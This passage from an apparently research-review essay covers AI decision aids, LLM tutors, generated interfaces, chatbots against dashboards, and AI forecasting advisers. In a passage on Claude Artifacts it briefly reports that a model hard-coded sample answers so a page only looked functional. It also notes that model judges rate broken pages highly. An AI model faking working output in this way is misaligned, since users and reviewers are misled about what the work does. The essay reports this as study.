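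The log came from 142 people who each answered 24 questions with randomly chosen help. That is about 3,400 answers for 256 combinations of situation and help, or roughly 13 per combination, which is little evidence for picking the best of four types of help for each situation.

### Accuracy improved, learning mostly did not

Buçinca and colleagues tested the policies on new people, 316 in a first experiment and 964 in a second. Everyone answered questions alone, then with one kind of support, then alone again. The most important comparison group always saw advice with an explanation, which is the usual fixed design.

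| Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy policy against the fixed design, on accuracy with help | better | better |
| Learning policy against the fixed design, on later unaided accuracy | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Learning policy against accuracy policy, on later unaided accuracy | better, but only for people low in need for cognition | no clear difference |

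In the second experiment, the accuracy policy also beat explanations alone and randomly chosen help. In the first, people high in need for cognition got 75 per cent right with the policy, compared with 59 per cent for people alone and 71 per cent for the AI alone. People and AI together rarely outperform both.

It did so mainly by withholding wrong advice. But it could do this only because the researchers had told it which advice was wrong, a simplification they acknowledge is unrealistic. With that information and only two options, a system could simply recommend the other option and always be right. A real system can only estimate how likely its advice is to be right, and the gain would shrink as that estimate got worse.

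The learning policy never beat the fixed design. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the signal was weak, that the second experiment left fewer questions to learn from, and that the explanations gave facts about exercises without showing how to weigh one need against another. More simply, none of the four kinds of help taught people reliably better than the others, so the policy had little to gain by choosing among them.

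Need for cognition did affect what the system learned to do. When the goal was learning, it gave people low in this trait explanations without advice more often, which forces some thinking. People high in it tended to think anyway, and they learned about as much under any policy. People low in need for cognition opened on-request advice only 21 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for the others. Help on request was therefore nearly the same as no help for them, and the system had learned to use the two almost interchangeably for that group when the AI was wrong.

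In the second experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from advice with explanations (p = 0.04). With explanations alone, they also followed the AI's wrong suggestions more often (p = 0.04). Buçinca and colleagues had expected effort to protect people against bad advice, but it seems that people can think hard about a misleading explanation and still be convinced by it.

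### Explaining the mistake a person is likely to make

The same group then tried to write better explanations in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024). A contrastive explanation gives the reasons the AI's choice is better than the one the person probably had in mind and leaves out what the two have in common, whereas an ordinary explanation lists the reasons for the AI's choice.

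The system needs a model of the person as well as a model of the task. The researchers fitted one scoring rule to a kinesiologist's choices of exercise and another to the choices of ordinary people without help. For each new case, the first rule supplies the recommendation and the second supplies the likely wrong answer. The system compares them feature by feature:

$$\Delta = w \circ g(x, y_{\text{AI}}) - w \circ g(x, y_{\text{likely}})$$

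Here $g(x,y)$ lists how well exercise $y$ fits person $x$ on each feature, $w$ lists how much the expert cares about each feature, and $\circ$ multiplies the two lists item by item. In one of the study's cases, Natalie is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates, while most people would choose resistance training. Suppose, using invented figures, that pilates scores 3 for flexibility, 1 for muscle and 1 for being an indoor group activity, while resistance training scores 0, 2 and 1. The differences are +3, −1 and 0. The explanation therefore gives flexibility as the reason to choose pilates, includes the point that resistance training builds more muscle, and omits the setting. The language model GPT-4 turned the comparison into sentences.

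In the experiment, 628 people chose among seven exercises for each fictional person. They made five choices alone, 14 with their assigned form of help, and five more alone.

| Help during the 14 choices | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer, shown after they gave it | 43% |
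| Contrast with the likely wrong answer | 47% |

Scores on a five-question test straight afterwards were 8 percentage points higher with the explanation that drew a contrast with the likely wrong answer than with the ordinary explanation (p = 0.02 after correction for multiple tests). Accuracy while people had the help was about the same, 56 per cent against 58. So a change in wording taught people more with little or no loss of accuracy in their decisions, a result the learned policies had not produced. The advantage amounts to less than half a question, and nobody knows whether it lasts.

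Whether anticipating the mistake is what made the difference is less certain. The advantage over a random alternative was only borderline (p = 0.09), and the explanation that addressed the person's actual answer was not significantly better than the ordinary one. Buçinca and colleagues expect a model of each individual to do better than their model of the average person. But the person's own answer is the best possible individual prediction, and it scored no higher. (It also came after people had committed themselves, and many dislike having their decisions corrected, so the comparison is not clean.)

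The advantage of AI over no help looks larger than it should, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20 per cent from the groups with AI and seem not to have applied the rule to the group without it. This does not affect the comparison between kinds of explanation.

### Tutors that adapt to the learner

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, asked more directly whether an explanation should address the individual's mistake. They taught 400 adults to turn descriptions of fences into equations. After each of three practice problems, people received either the correct answer alone, the answer with a standard explanation, that explanation plus a few sentences from a language model about their error, or leading questions from a tutor until they corrected the error themselves.

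The personalised explanations made no detectable difference to test scores. On questions like the ones they had practised, people who had the questioning tutor scored 9 points higher than those who read explanations (0.24 standard deviations, p = 0.048).

One participant was given a problem about a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate that needs none, and wrote $x + 2y = 500$. The tutor asked for the perimeter without the gate, and the participant answered $2x + 2y$. The tutor then asked how the gate changes that. When the participant removed a whole side, the tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only 10 feet of it, and the participant arrived at $2x + 2y - 10 = 500$. After 64 per cent of errors, sessions like this ended in a correct answer.

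This tutor adapted to each reply, and the learner still did the work. Tutoring took 13.3 minutes on average, compared with about 7 for the explanations. Asher and colleagues did not include a group that spent the extra six minutes on more practice problems, which might have gained as much. The tutor's advantage did not extend to questions that tested other skills.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of an adaptive system with a fixed one, from a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. Every student had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which held back answers until they had made a real attempt. Half worked through practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem from four levels.

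The algorithm describes a student's progress in a module with three numbers: where they started, the highest level they could reach and how fast they improved. It keeps many guesses at these numbers and gives more weight to the ones that fit the student's behaviour. The evidence includes a language model's judgement of how many serious attempts the student made and whether they asked the chatbot for explanations or just answers. The algorithm then simulates many possible sequences of problems, picks the one with the best predicted result, sets its first problem and repeats the process.

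Among 770 students from both groups, those with adaptive sequencing scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a paper exam taken without AI (p < 0.05). That would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Chung and colleagues equate the gain to six to nine months of schooling, which is surprisingly large for reordering problems in a five-month course. The conversion also relies on typical learning rates from other subjects and countries.

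Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations from adaptive sequencing, and students with prior Python skill gained 0.008. This is consistent with the idea that novices benefit most from guidance, but the difference between the two groups has a p-value of about 0.13, estimated from the published figures, so it may be partly chance. There was no sign that adaptive sequencing harmed the more experienced students. Students with adaptive and fixed sequences completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent longer and made more attempts, and the researchers' analysis attributes nearly all of the gain to this extra work. A better fixed sequence might also have kept students working. The adaptive group also got harder problems on average, and the evidence that harder problems alone would not help comes from a pilot with 28 students.

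Tutors that respond only when students ask have done less well. In Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026), low-performing students in 18 Tennessee middle schools used Khan Academy, an online practice site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, similar to the gain from Khan Academy without AI. The median student messaged the tutor in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Chalkbeat reports that the comparison group had other mathematics software and small-group teaching, so the trial could not isolate the tutor's effect.

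A tutor can avoid the problem by stepping in after every error, as Asher and colleagues' tutor did. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports tentative support for this approach in mathematics practice that required three correct answers in a row. The requirement alone did not improve scores on a delayed test. Scores were most promising when the AI tutor was part of the routine for correcting mistakes, but the gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material that students had practised.

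The largest gains over fixed help come from a small British trial in which expert tutors checked every message that an AI drafted. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) describes the trial, which involved 165 students in five schools, as exploratory. According to Eedi's *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children*, a company account, students solved 66.2 per cent of problems on new topics after supervised AI tutoring and 60.7 per cent after human tutoring alone. Human tutors beat Eedi's standard written hints, which are the same for everyone, by 4.5 points, so the supervised AI was about 10 points above the hints. The trial does not show what the AI would have achieved unsupervised.

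Most of these tests came soon after practice. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and found much less evidence on help that depends on the learner's state, and even less on whether learning lasts or carries over to new problems.

### Does the skill matter if help is always available?

If the help will always be there, an exam without it tests a skill nobody needs. The practice scores from the Turkish school would then be the ones that matter, and on those, students using even the plain chatbot did better than students using the textbook. In the exercise experiments, the simulated AI chose correctly 71 per cent of the time, people using it reached 58 per cent at best, and the best-taught group got 47 per cent right alone. An organisation that wants good exercise recommendations should therefore use the AI's answers and spend nothing on training.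 The chatbot's mistakes in mathematics are also a weaker argument against relying on it than they were in 2023, since current models seldom fail on school problems.

The counterargument is that people need skill to recognise bad advice. When the AI was wrong in the contrastive experiment, people with its help chose correctly 14 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people working alone. People also need skills in case the help stops. Buçinca and colleagues cite a firm whose accountants turned out to have lost skills when it discontinued a system they had relied on for years, and Bastani and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's advice that pilots limit their use of autopilot to stay in practice. Becoming more competent also helps make work satisfying, which matters even if it never changes a decision.

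But the experiments give little support to the idea that teaching people helps them catch the AI's mistakes. People who saw contrastive explanations learned more than those who saw ordinary ones, yet both groups followed wrong advice 58 per cent of the time. This may be because the alternative shown in the contrastive explanations was also wrong in those cases, or because people were still learning. None of these experiments taught people first and then tested them alongside an AI that was sometimes wrong.

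Whether contrastive explanations are worth using may depend on how often people will have to decide alone. The explanations raised later unaided accuracy by 8 points and may have lowered accuracy with help by 2. If that loss is real, they are worth using when people make more than a fifth of their decisions without help (8 × 0.2 = 2 × 0.8). If the loss is due to chance, they are worth using everywhere. A tutor that doubles the time each decision takes would be much harder to justify, unless the training is short and the skill lasts.

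Tutoring also needs a known correct answer, which live decisions lack. The Turkish tutor and the fence tutor could give reliable hints because they had the correct answer before the conversation started. A loan officer's system cannot have that answer for today's applicant, who has not yet repaid or defaulted, but it does have records of what happened to last year's applicants. It could give plain advice on current applications and use old ones for practice, asking the officer to decide first and then asking questions about any mistakes.

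## Interfaces that language models write for each request

The adaptive systems described so far work within limits that designers set in advance, such as eight website designs or four levels of difficulty. A language model can write the whole display itself, which researchers call a generative interface. When someone asked Google Research's system to explain fractals, it produced a web page with sliders for building a snowflake-shaped fractal step by step and a calculator for its dimension. Generative interfaces can fit a request more closely than stock designs, but nobody tests them before the user sees them.

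### From a request to a working page

Software that builds interfaces is older than language models. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes SUPPLE, which searched possible layouts for the one that scored best on a formula covering the device and the user's abilities and preferences. SUPPLE could choose only among layouts its designers had defined.

*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's system avoids this limit. The model receives the request and long instructions on planning, examples, technical rules and common errors to avoid. It can search the web and generate images. It then writes a complete web page, and small programs correct common faults.

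In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford and Georgia Tech split the work into more steps. As an invented example of these steps, suppose a factory manager asks which cutting machine wastes the most energy while idle.

1. The model lists what the page needs, such as a ranking of machines and a choice of dates.
2. It maps the views and how the user moves between them, for instance from the ranking to one machine's history.
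3. It describes each control as a finite state machine, written $(S, E, \delta, s_0)$. $S$ is the set of states the control can be in, $E$ is the set of things the user can do, $\delta$ gives the next state after each action, and $s_0$ is the starting state. A date control might start at "this week" and move to "this month" when the manager clicks a button.
4. It writes the code, using ready-made parts such as charts and calculators and material from the web.
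5. It writes a scoring guide for this request, produces several versions of the page and scores each out of 100. It then rewrites the best one to fix its faults, and stops when a version scores 90 or after five rounds.

Repeated repair (step 5) seems to matter more than the formal plan. When people compared cut-down versions of the system with the full one, a version that wrote the page once from a plan in ordinary language won 13 per cent of comparisons. Adding the formal plan raised this to 17 per cent, and then adding repeated repair, even with a standard scoring guide, raised it to 31 per cent.

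The repair step has a weakness, because a language model both writes the page and judges it. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), from the University of Hong Kong and Microsoft Research, warns that a model acting as judge can score a page highly even if its controls cannot submit what the user wants. The researchers therefore revised their scoring rules by checking the scores against whether tasks had succeeded.

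### What raters preferred

Google's team took 92 requests from LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and showed each pair of results to two raters. Chen and colleagues used 100 requests written by a language model, had three people judge each pair, and took the majority view.

| Generated page compared with | Preferred the page | Preferred the alternative | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
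| Google: formatted text from a chatbot | 82.8% | 13.9% | 3.3% |
| Google: a page by a human expert | 35.3% | 50.0% | 14.7% |
| Stanford: text from Claude 3.7 | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Stanford: text from GPT-4o | 69% | 30% | 1% |
| Stanford: text, on participants' own requests | 50.8% | 41.1% | 8.2% |

Google counts both wins (35.3 per cent) and ties (14.7 per cent) when it claims that its pages are at least comparable to expert ones in half of cases. The experts were freelance web developers, whom Google encouraged to use AI tools.

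The Stanford paper reports "up to a 72% improvement" for generated interfaces over text. That figure is the 84 per cent of comparisons the interfaces won minus the 12 per cent they lost against Claude 3.7, the weakest opponent. Claude 3.7 had built its own interactive page in 26 per cent of its responses, and the researchers removed those pages to keep the comparison between interfaces and text. The same subtraction gives 39 points against GPT-4o, and about 10 points when 76 people supplied 380 of their own typical requests.

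That last result is the most informative for adaptive displays because it shows that the preferred format depends on the person and the request. People preferred the plain answer for 41 per cent of their own requests. About 30 per cent of participants preferred the generated page at least four times out of five, about 18 per cent preferred text as consistently, and the rest varied by request. A system that correctly chose when to answer in plain text would therefore please more people than one that always built a page, and Chen and colleagues suggest adding a classifier to make that choice.

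Google's raters saw finished pages, so they did not have to wait. Generating a page often takes a minute or two, though the wait is about half that if the user starts on a partly finished page. The Stanford system can take several minutes. Some of the 83 per cent who preferred Google's pages would presumably have chosen the text if it had arrived a minute before the page.

Neither set of ratings measures accuracy. A rater can prefer a clear, attractive page even if it contains a wrong figure or teaches them nothing.

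### Whether people get more right

*From Passive Consumption to Active Interaction*, a 2026 study of help with reading mathematical proofs, found that people clearly preferred a chatbot with interactive help to a plain one and agreed that it helped them learn. But their quiz scores were similar, at 80.0 per cent with the interactive version and 77.5 per cent with the plain one. Individual scores were spread about 12 points around each average, so the gap could easily be chance.

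*Explorable Proofs* (2026) found a clearer benefit. Readers who could click on steps of a proof to see worked examples answered comprehension questions more correctly and in more detail than readers with the baseline tool. They opened an average of 10.8 examples each, while the baseline group asked an average of 2.8 questions. A formal version of the proof supported the examples, which made them quick to call up. The researchers cannot separate the effect of this design from the effects of novelty or greater interaction.

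*When Interfaces Speak* measures success most strictly. Its tasks are requests, such as changing a flight booking, that leave out several details. One AI agent searches the database, and another writes a form that covers only the undecided details and offers only options found in the database. The first agent then makes the change, which counts as correct only if the database ends up exactly as it should.

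On 300 tasks, this set-up's success rate was on average 4.5 percentage points higher than that of smolagents, another framework for running AI agents. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, which raises every system's score. Special training had a far greater effect, raising a small model from 9 to 58 per cent, ahead of the much larger Claude Opus 5 at 47 per cent. In a survey of reviewers, dialogues averaged 1.2 rounds with generated forms and 3.4 with text. But the users in the 300 tasks were simulations that knew what they wanted and did not misread forms or lose track of the options as people might.

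*Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026) compared generated displays with a fixed one. Each of the 300 participants chose a goal: walking more, reducing screen time or eating better. Sixty of them got the same plain tracker, similar to Apple Health. The others got an app that a language model wrote for them during the session. In two of the four versions of this app, the model had information about the person's interests, and in two the person could ask for changes.

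The generated apps did no better than the fixed tracker on any outcome the researchers had specified in advance. Among the generated apps, those built with knowledge of a person's interests felt more like that person's own. People who asked for more revisions were less satisfied, perhaps because dissatisfied people ask for more revisions. With 60 people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The outcomes were people's own ratings at the end of the session, so they do not show whether anyone walked more.

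### A chat answer or a dashboard

Two experiments with factory data tested a simpler choice, between a chatbot and a fixed dashboard. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes the smaller one, in which 20 people, mostly computer science students, looked up one fact and solved one harder problem with each interface. One of the harder problems was to find the cutting machine that would benefit most from switching off automatically when idle.

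The chatbot was clearly faster on two tasks, taking 41 and 46 per cent less time, and clearly more accurate on one of those. The dashboard was slightly faster on the other two tasks, but with ten people per interface on each task, those differences could be due to chance. Twelve people rated the chatbot more useful, and two the dashboard. But when asked which they would use if they had to be sure of the answer, 18 chose the dashboard, two said both, and nobody chose the chatbot alone. Some had asked the chatbot the same question again to see whether its answer would change.

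In the larger experiment, 134 managers reported a lower workload with the chatbot than with the dashboard, though the difference was smaller on harder tasks. Both interfaces used the same year of artificial factory data. The chatbot used GPT-4o with functions for retrieving machine signals, alarms and maintenance records, and the dashboard had charts and filters.

| Task | Accuracy, chat | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chat | Time, dashboard |
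|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 s | 118 s |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 s | 339 s |

Across the three tasks, accuracy was 76 per cent with the chatbot and 73 per cent with the dashboard, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.19). The chatbot's accuracy advantage was significantly smaller on the hard task than on the easy one. People using the chatbot were significantly faster only on the easy task, where they finished 37 seconds sooner.

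By these averages, if the three tasks were equally common, an adaptive system that showed the faster interface for each task would take 200 seconds on average, against 213 for the dashboard alone and 223 for the chatbot alone. The gain over the best fixed display is about 12 seconds, or 6 per cent, in time and about one percentage point in accuracy. The time saving depends on the dashboard really being faster on the two harder tasks, which the data do not establish. If it is not, the chatbot is the best fixed display and switching gains nothing.

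A page that takes a minute to generate would add five times as much time as perfect switching saves. People with the chatbot finished the whole easy task in 81 seconds.

The experiment's design may also explain part of the chatbot's speed. Of the 64 people who used it, 29 pasted in part of a task's text, and they were about 59 seconds faster on average than those who did not. Managers at work rarely have a written question ready to paste. Figliè and colleagues also scored the harder tasks by the simplest defensible rules, so some reasonable answers may have counted as mistakes. One of the researchers has a senior role at Zerynth, whose dashboard the team used in the first study and partly imitated in the second.

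### Why the chatbot's advantage shrinks

Cognitive fit, the match between display and task, explains this result only after some adjustment. The easy task was to find the day with the lowest consumption, a comparison that should suit a chart, but the chatbot did better. Figliè and colleagues suggest that on such a simple task, navigating the dashboard takes more effort than a well-matched display saves. The harder tasks were mostly analytical, which should favour words and numbers over graphs, yet the chatbot lost its lead. For these tasks, they draw on Vessey's later work, which holds that people cope with more demanding analysis by relying more on what they can see at a glance. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the results, and following the basic theory would have led to the wrong choice of display in both cases.

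Reddy (2026), in *The Keyhole Effect*, offers a more specific explanation, which is that a chat hides earlier results. Each new answer pushes the previous ones off the screen, so the user has to remember them or scroll back. Reddy, the chief scientist at a company called Cornerstone AI Labs, expresses the overload as

$$O = \max(0,\ m - v - W)$$

where $m$ is the number of items a person needs in order to reason correctly, $v$ is the number visible at once, and $W$ is the capacity of working memory, about four items. Suppose an analysis involves eight items, such as filters, charts and possible explanations. If a chat shows one of them at a time, the overload is 8 − 1 − 4 = 3. A dashboard that shows seven of them causes none. On these assumptions, a chat overloads people only when a task involves six or more items, which would explain why the managers' chatbot lost its lead as the tasks grew.

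The numbers are illustrative, and Reddy reports no experiment. Counting a chat answer as one visible item also understates what chat can show, since a single answer can contain a table. More importantly, a chatbot can reduce $m$. When it finds the day with the lowest consumption, the user has one date to remember and no comparison to make. The formula therefore disfavors chat mainly when people have to combine several answers or check one against the data. The managers seem to have wanted such checks. They were no more willing to act on the chatbot's answer alone than on the dashboard's, but they were more willing to act on the chatbot's if they could verify it with another tool.

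Figliè and colleagues recommend combining a chatbot with a dashboard, so that the chatbot answers a question and then points to the relevant chart. A dashboard with a chat box beside it could be the same for everyone. It may be the best fixed display, but neither experiment tested it.

### Keeping a display that works

Letting people keep the tools a model builds for them is another way to stop results from disappearing. The system in *TASKARTISAN* (Chen and Pavel, 2026) lets people describe or sketch a widget, such as a table comparing colleges, which a language model then writes. The widget stays on a large canvas, where users can drag new data onto it or connect it to other widgets.

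Twelve professionals each played a counsellor advising three students on careers or colleges. They did one such exercise with the widgets and one with Claude Artifacts, a chat assistant that can also build interactive pages. Both systems could generate displays, so the comparison is mainly between reusable tools and a conversation.

| | Chat assistant | Reusable widgets |
|---|---|---|
| First student | 14.0 min | 21.1 min |
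| Second and third students together | 7.8 min | 4.3 min |
| Total | 21.9 min | 25.3 min |
| Completed every step | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Setting up the widgets took 7.1 minutes longer, and each further student then took about 1.75 minutes less, so the time saved makes up for the longer set-up after about four more students. The set-up is worthwhile for a counsellor with a full caseload, but not for a question that comes up once. Seven of the 12 said that widgets were unnecessary for quick, one-off analysis. People without programming experience found the set-up hardest, because they had to specify both the analysis and the page.

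People also felt they had performed better with the widgets and found them less frustrating. More of them produced all the required charts and recommendations with the widgets, but the completion figures don't measure whether the recommendations were good advice for the students.

### When the layout changes each time

People find things on a screen quickly once they learn where they are. A manager who opens the same dashboard every morning looks straight at the top left corner for the machine alarms, which works only if the alarms stay there. Reddy uses this point to argue against chat, but then lists generated interfaces among the remedies, even though writing a new page for each request can move everything.

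Learning a new layout is the cost of switching in the formula for the gain over the best fixed display, and users of generated pages may have to do it with every request. None of these studies measured how long it takes. The managers' first task gives a very rough idea, because the dashboard was 37 seconds slower and Figliè and colleagues attribute part of that difference to learning its views and controls. A generated page should take less effort to learn than a full dashboard, since it contains only what the request needs. But people may not get the benefit of practice that they get with a dashboard if each page is new.

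*DuetUI* (2025) describes a system in which a person and an AI agent build an interface together. One participant said it would be "quite unnerving if you saw a completely different interface every time" they opened their phone. Another praised DuetUI because its pages stayed broadly consistent.

Google's team found that adding a detailed style to the instructions makes the model use the same colours and fonts on every page, but this does not by itself keep a filter in the same place from one page to the next. *Maru* (2026) records rules about how a person likes information organised, which the person can read and edit, and applies them to each new page. In a study of 12 people, the rules helped participants shape pages to their needs, but some rules carried over to places where they got in the way. The researchers conclude that there should be limits on carrying rules over. A rule for comparing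 hotels by price may not help when the same person is reading reviews of one hotel.

### Well-made pages with wrong content

Faults in a page's code are easy to notice because a button fails or a chart does not appear. They are also becoming rare. In Google's tests, 29 per cent of pages from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash model had such errors, and none from Gemini 3 did. Wrong figures in a working chart cause no visible failure, and a good layout may make people more likely to believe them.

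Chen and colleagues found some evidence of this in their raters' comments. Of the comments about credibility or professionalism, 86.5 per cent favoured the generated page, and raters described it as more authoritative. Many also thought that both answers were reasonable, so the headings, panels and tidy arrangement were part of what impressed them. The researchers warn that this polish could make people overconfident in pages that contain made-up information.

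A page can also look like a tool without working as one. Chen and Pavel asked six professionals to build something for their own jobs with Claude Artifacts. One of them, a business analyst, made a page meant to turn business formulas into database queries. It looked good with the sample formulas but did nothing with new ones, because the model had written the sample answers into the page. The researchers also sampled 100 published data-analysis pages, and 80 had no controls beyond basic navigation.

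People who do catch an error may stop using the system altogether. One DuetUI participant said that wrong information had destroyed their trust in it, and that such trust is "very hard to win back". People who miss the error are worse off, because they act on it.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large preregistered experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Links to sources reduced overreliance. A generated page is more like a longer explanation than a source, unless its designers require it to show where each figure came from.

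The safest designs have the model write as few facts as possible. In *When Interfaces Speak*, the options on a form come from database records, so the user should not be able to pick a flight that does not exist. A factory page could calculate each bar in a chart from the machine logs and link it to the relevant entries. The model would still choose which machines and dates to include, and even a chart with accurate bars can lead the manager to the wrong choice if it omits the worst machine.

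## Forecasting with an AI assistant

Forecasting is a fairly clean test of whether an adviser improves people's judgement, because a model cannot have memorised an answer that did not yet exist, and anyone can score the forecast exactly after the event. Until then, a forecast has no record to link to, unlike a generated chart, which can link each bar to the machine log behind it.

### How forecasts are scored

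The usual measure for events is the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities someone gave and what happened:

$$B = \sum_{c=1}^{C} (f_c - o_c)^2$$

Here $C$ is the number of possible outcomes, $f_c$ is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome $c$, and $o_c$ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. The best score is 0 and the worst is 2.

Suppose someone gives a 70 per cent chance that petrol in Nairobi will cost more in November than in October. If it does, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. If it does not, the score is 0.98. Answering 50 per cent scores 0.5 either way.

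Forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is 70 per cent, a forecaster who says so averages 0.42. One who exaggerates to 90 per cent averages 0.50, no better than someone who knows nothing and says 50 per cent. On yes-or-no questions, some researchers count only one of the two terms, which halves every score, so scores from different studies are often not comparable.

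### A good adviser and a bad one

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked people recruited online to forecast six quantities for the end of December (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). The analysis covered 991 people. Participants had to consult a chat assistant at least once and could send it up to 25 messages. The most accurate had a chance of winning $100.

Two groups had assistants without internet access, built on GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest language models. The researchers told the good adviser to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Its instructions were to start from the base rate (how often similar things have happened before), adjust for what was different this time, weigh the arguments on both sides and often give a range. The researchers told the bad adviser to neglect base rates and be overconfident.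 The control group had a much weaker model, DaVinci-003, instructed never to forecast.

The measure was the gap between forecast and outcome, divided by the spread of the control group's errors on that question, so lower is better. The last two columns show how far off each adviser was when the researchers simply gave it the question.

| Question | Control group | With good adviser | With bad adviser | Good adviser alone | Bad adviser alone |
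|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | −6% | +13% |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | +20% | +471% |
| Bitcoin network's computing power | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | −49% | +57% |
| Commercial flights worldwide | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −4% | +46% |
| New AI papers in December | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | −55% | +322% |
| Roubles per dollar | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | −15% | +70% |
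| Average | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 | | |
| Average without bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 | | |

Across all six questions, people's errors were 24 per cent smaller with the good adviser than in the control group, and 28 per cent smaller with the bad one. Both improvements were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the difference between the two advisers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

The bitcoin question distorts this comparison. It asked for the network's computing power, which Schoenegger and colleagues suspect many people confused with the price of a bitcoin. The median answer in the bad adviser's group was about 100,000 times higher than in the good adviser's group, and much closer to the truth. Without that question, the good adviser cut errors by 41 per cent and the bad one by 29 per cent, a significant difference (p = 0.024). Leaving the question out is reasonable, because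 mixing up two quantities is not really a forecasting error. But the researchers did so after seeing the data, and the exclusion moved the result towards their prediction. They had preregistered the main analysis, but later changed it to trim extreme errors in all three groups instead of only the control group, because a few extreme answers were dominating the averages.

### Why bad advice helped

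Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit came from the conversation itself, because talking through a question in numbers makes people think about it. The flights question suggests a simpler explanation, that any adviser giving a number of about the right size prevents wild guesses. On its own, the bad adviser's forecast was 46 per cent too high, yet its users had an average error of just 0.03 on a scale where 1 is the spread of the control group's errors. If they roughly followed its advice, an error of 46 per cent is tiny on this scale, so some people in the control group must have been out by many times the true figure.

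The bad adviser's forecast on the migrant question was nearly six times too high. People with the bad adviser did about as well as the control group on that question, and their error was twice that of people with the good adviser. So the quality of the advice did matter once the advice was bad enough.

The design can't separate the effect of conversation from the effect of being given a number. No group saw the adviser's forecast printed beside the question, which would have been the obvious fixed display, and the control group's assistant was both weaker and barred from forecasting. No group worked without an assistant either, and Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out that people would have done better with no AI, though they think it unlikely.

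Whether such a conversation adapts to the user depends partly on the definition. The replies depended on what the user typed, so a person could get a forecast by pasting in the question or criticism of their own reasoning by typing it in. But each adviser had one set of instructions for everyone, and nothing in the design inferred what a particular person needed. That makes it closer to a display that users rearrange themselves than to one that adapts to them.

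### Weaker forecasters, harder questions and crowds

The benefit was almost identical for more and less skilled forecasters (interaction p = 0.95 for the good adviser and 0.99 for the bad one), but this is weak evidence that skill makes no difference. The researchers split people into halves by skill using three quick probability questions, scored on accuracy and on how well they guessed other people's answers. In the control group, the "skilled" half did not do significantly better on the main questions (p = 0.23), so the test may barely have distinguished skilled forecasters from unskilled ones.

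Question difficulty made no significant difference either. Some of the control group rated how hard the questions were, and the migrant and bitcoin questions got the highest ratings. When the researchers excluded the bitcoin question, the bad adviser helped significantly less on hard questions (p = 0.004), but the migrant question was then the only hard one left.

The effect on crowds matters more for organisations that pool forecasts. A crowd's median or average is often more accurate than most of its members because their errors partly cancel. If one person guesses 80 and another 120 when the answer is 100, their average is exact. If both consult an adviser that says 130 and move halfway towards it, they guess 105 and 125. The lower guesser is now much closer to the answer and the higher one slightly further away, but their average is 15 too high.

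Schoenegger and colleagues compared the groups' median forecasts. Over all six questions, the median's error was 0.55 in the control group, 0.52 with the good adviser and 0.41 with the bad one, but the order changes when the bitcoin question is excluded.

| Five questions, without bitcoin | Average person's error | Crowd's error |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good adviser | 0.40 | 0.11 |
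| Bad adviser | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The bad adviser made the average person more accurate but nearly doubled the crowd's error. Schoenegger and colleagues conclude only that their data show no consistent harm to crowds, which is fair because so much depends on one question. They don't make clear whether the second column is the error of the median forecast or the median person's error. If it is the median person's error, bad advice prevented the most extreme guesses but made the typical person less accurate. Either way, an organisation that checked only average individual accuracy would have missed the harm to the crowd's forecast or the typical person's.

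Consulting several different assistants may not restore much variety. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four leading models from different companies forecast all 104 matches. The models made the same top pick in 92 per cent of them, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. (Favourites are often obvious in football, so some of this agreement is just good sense.)

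### People and statistical models in one tournament

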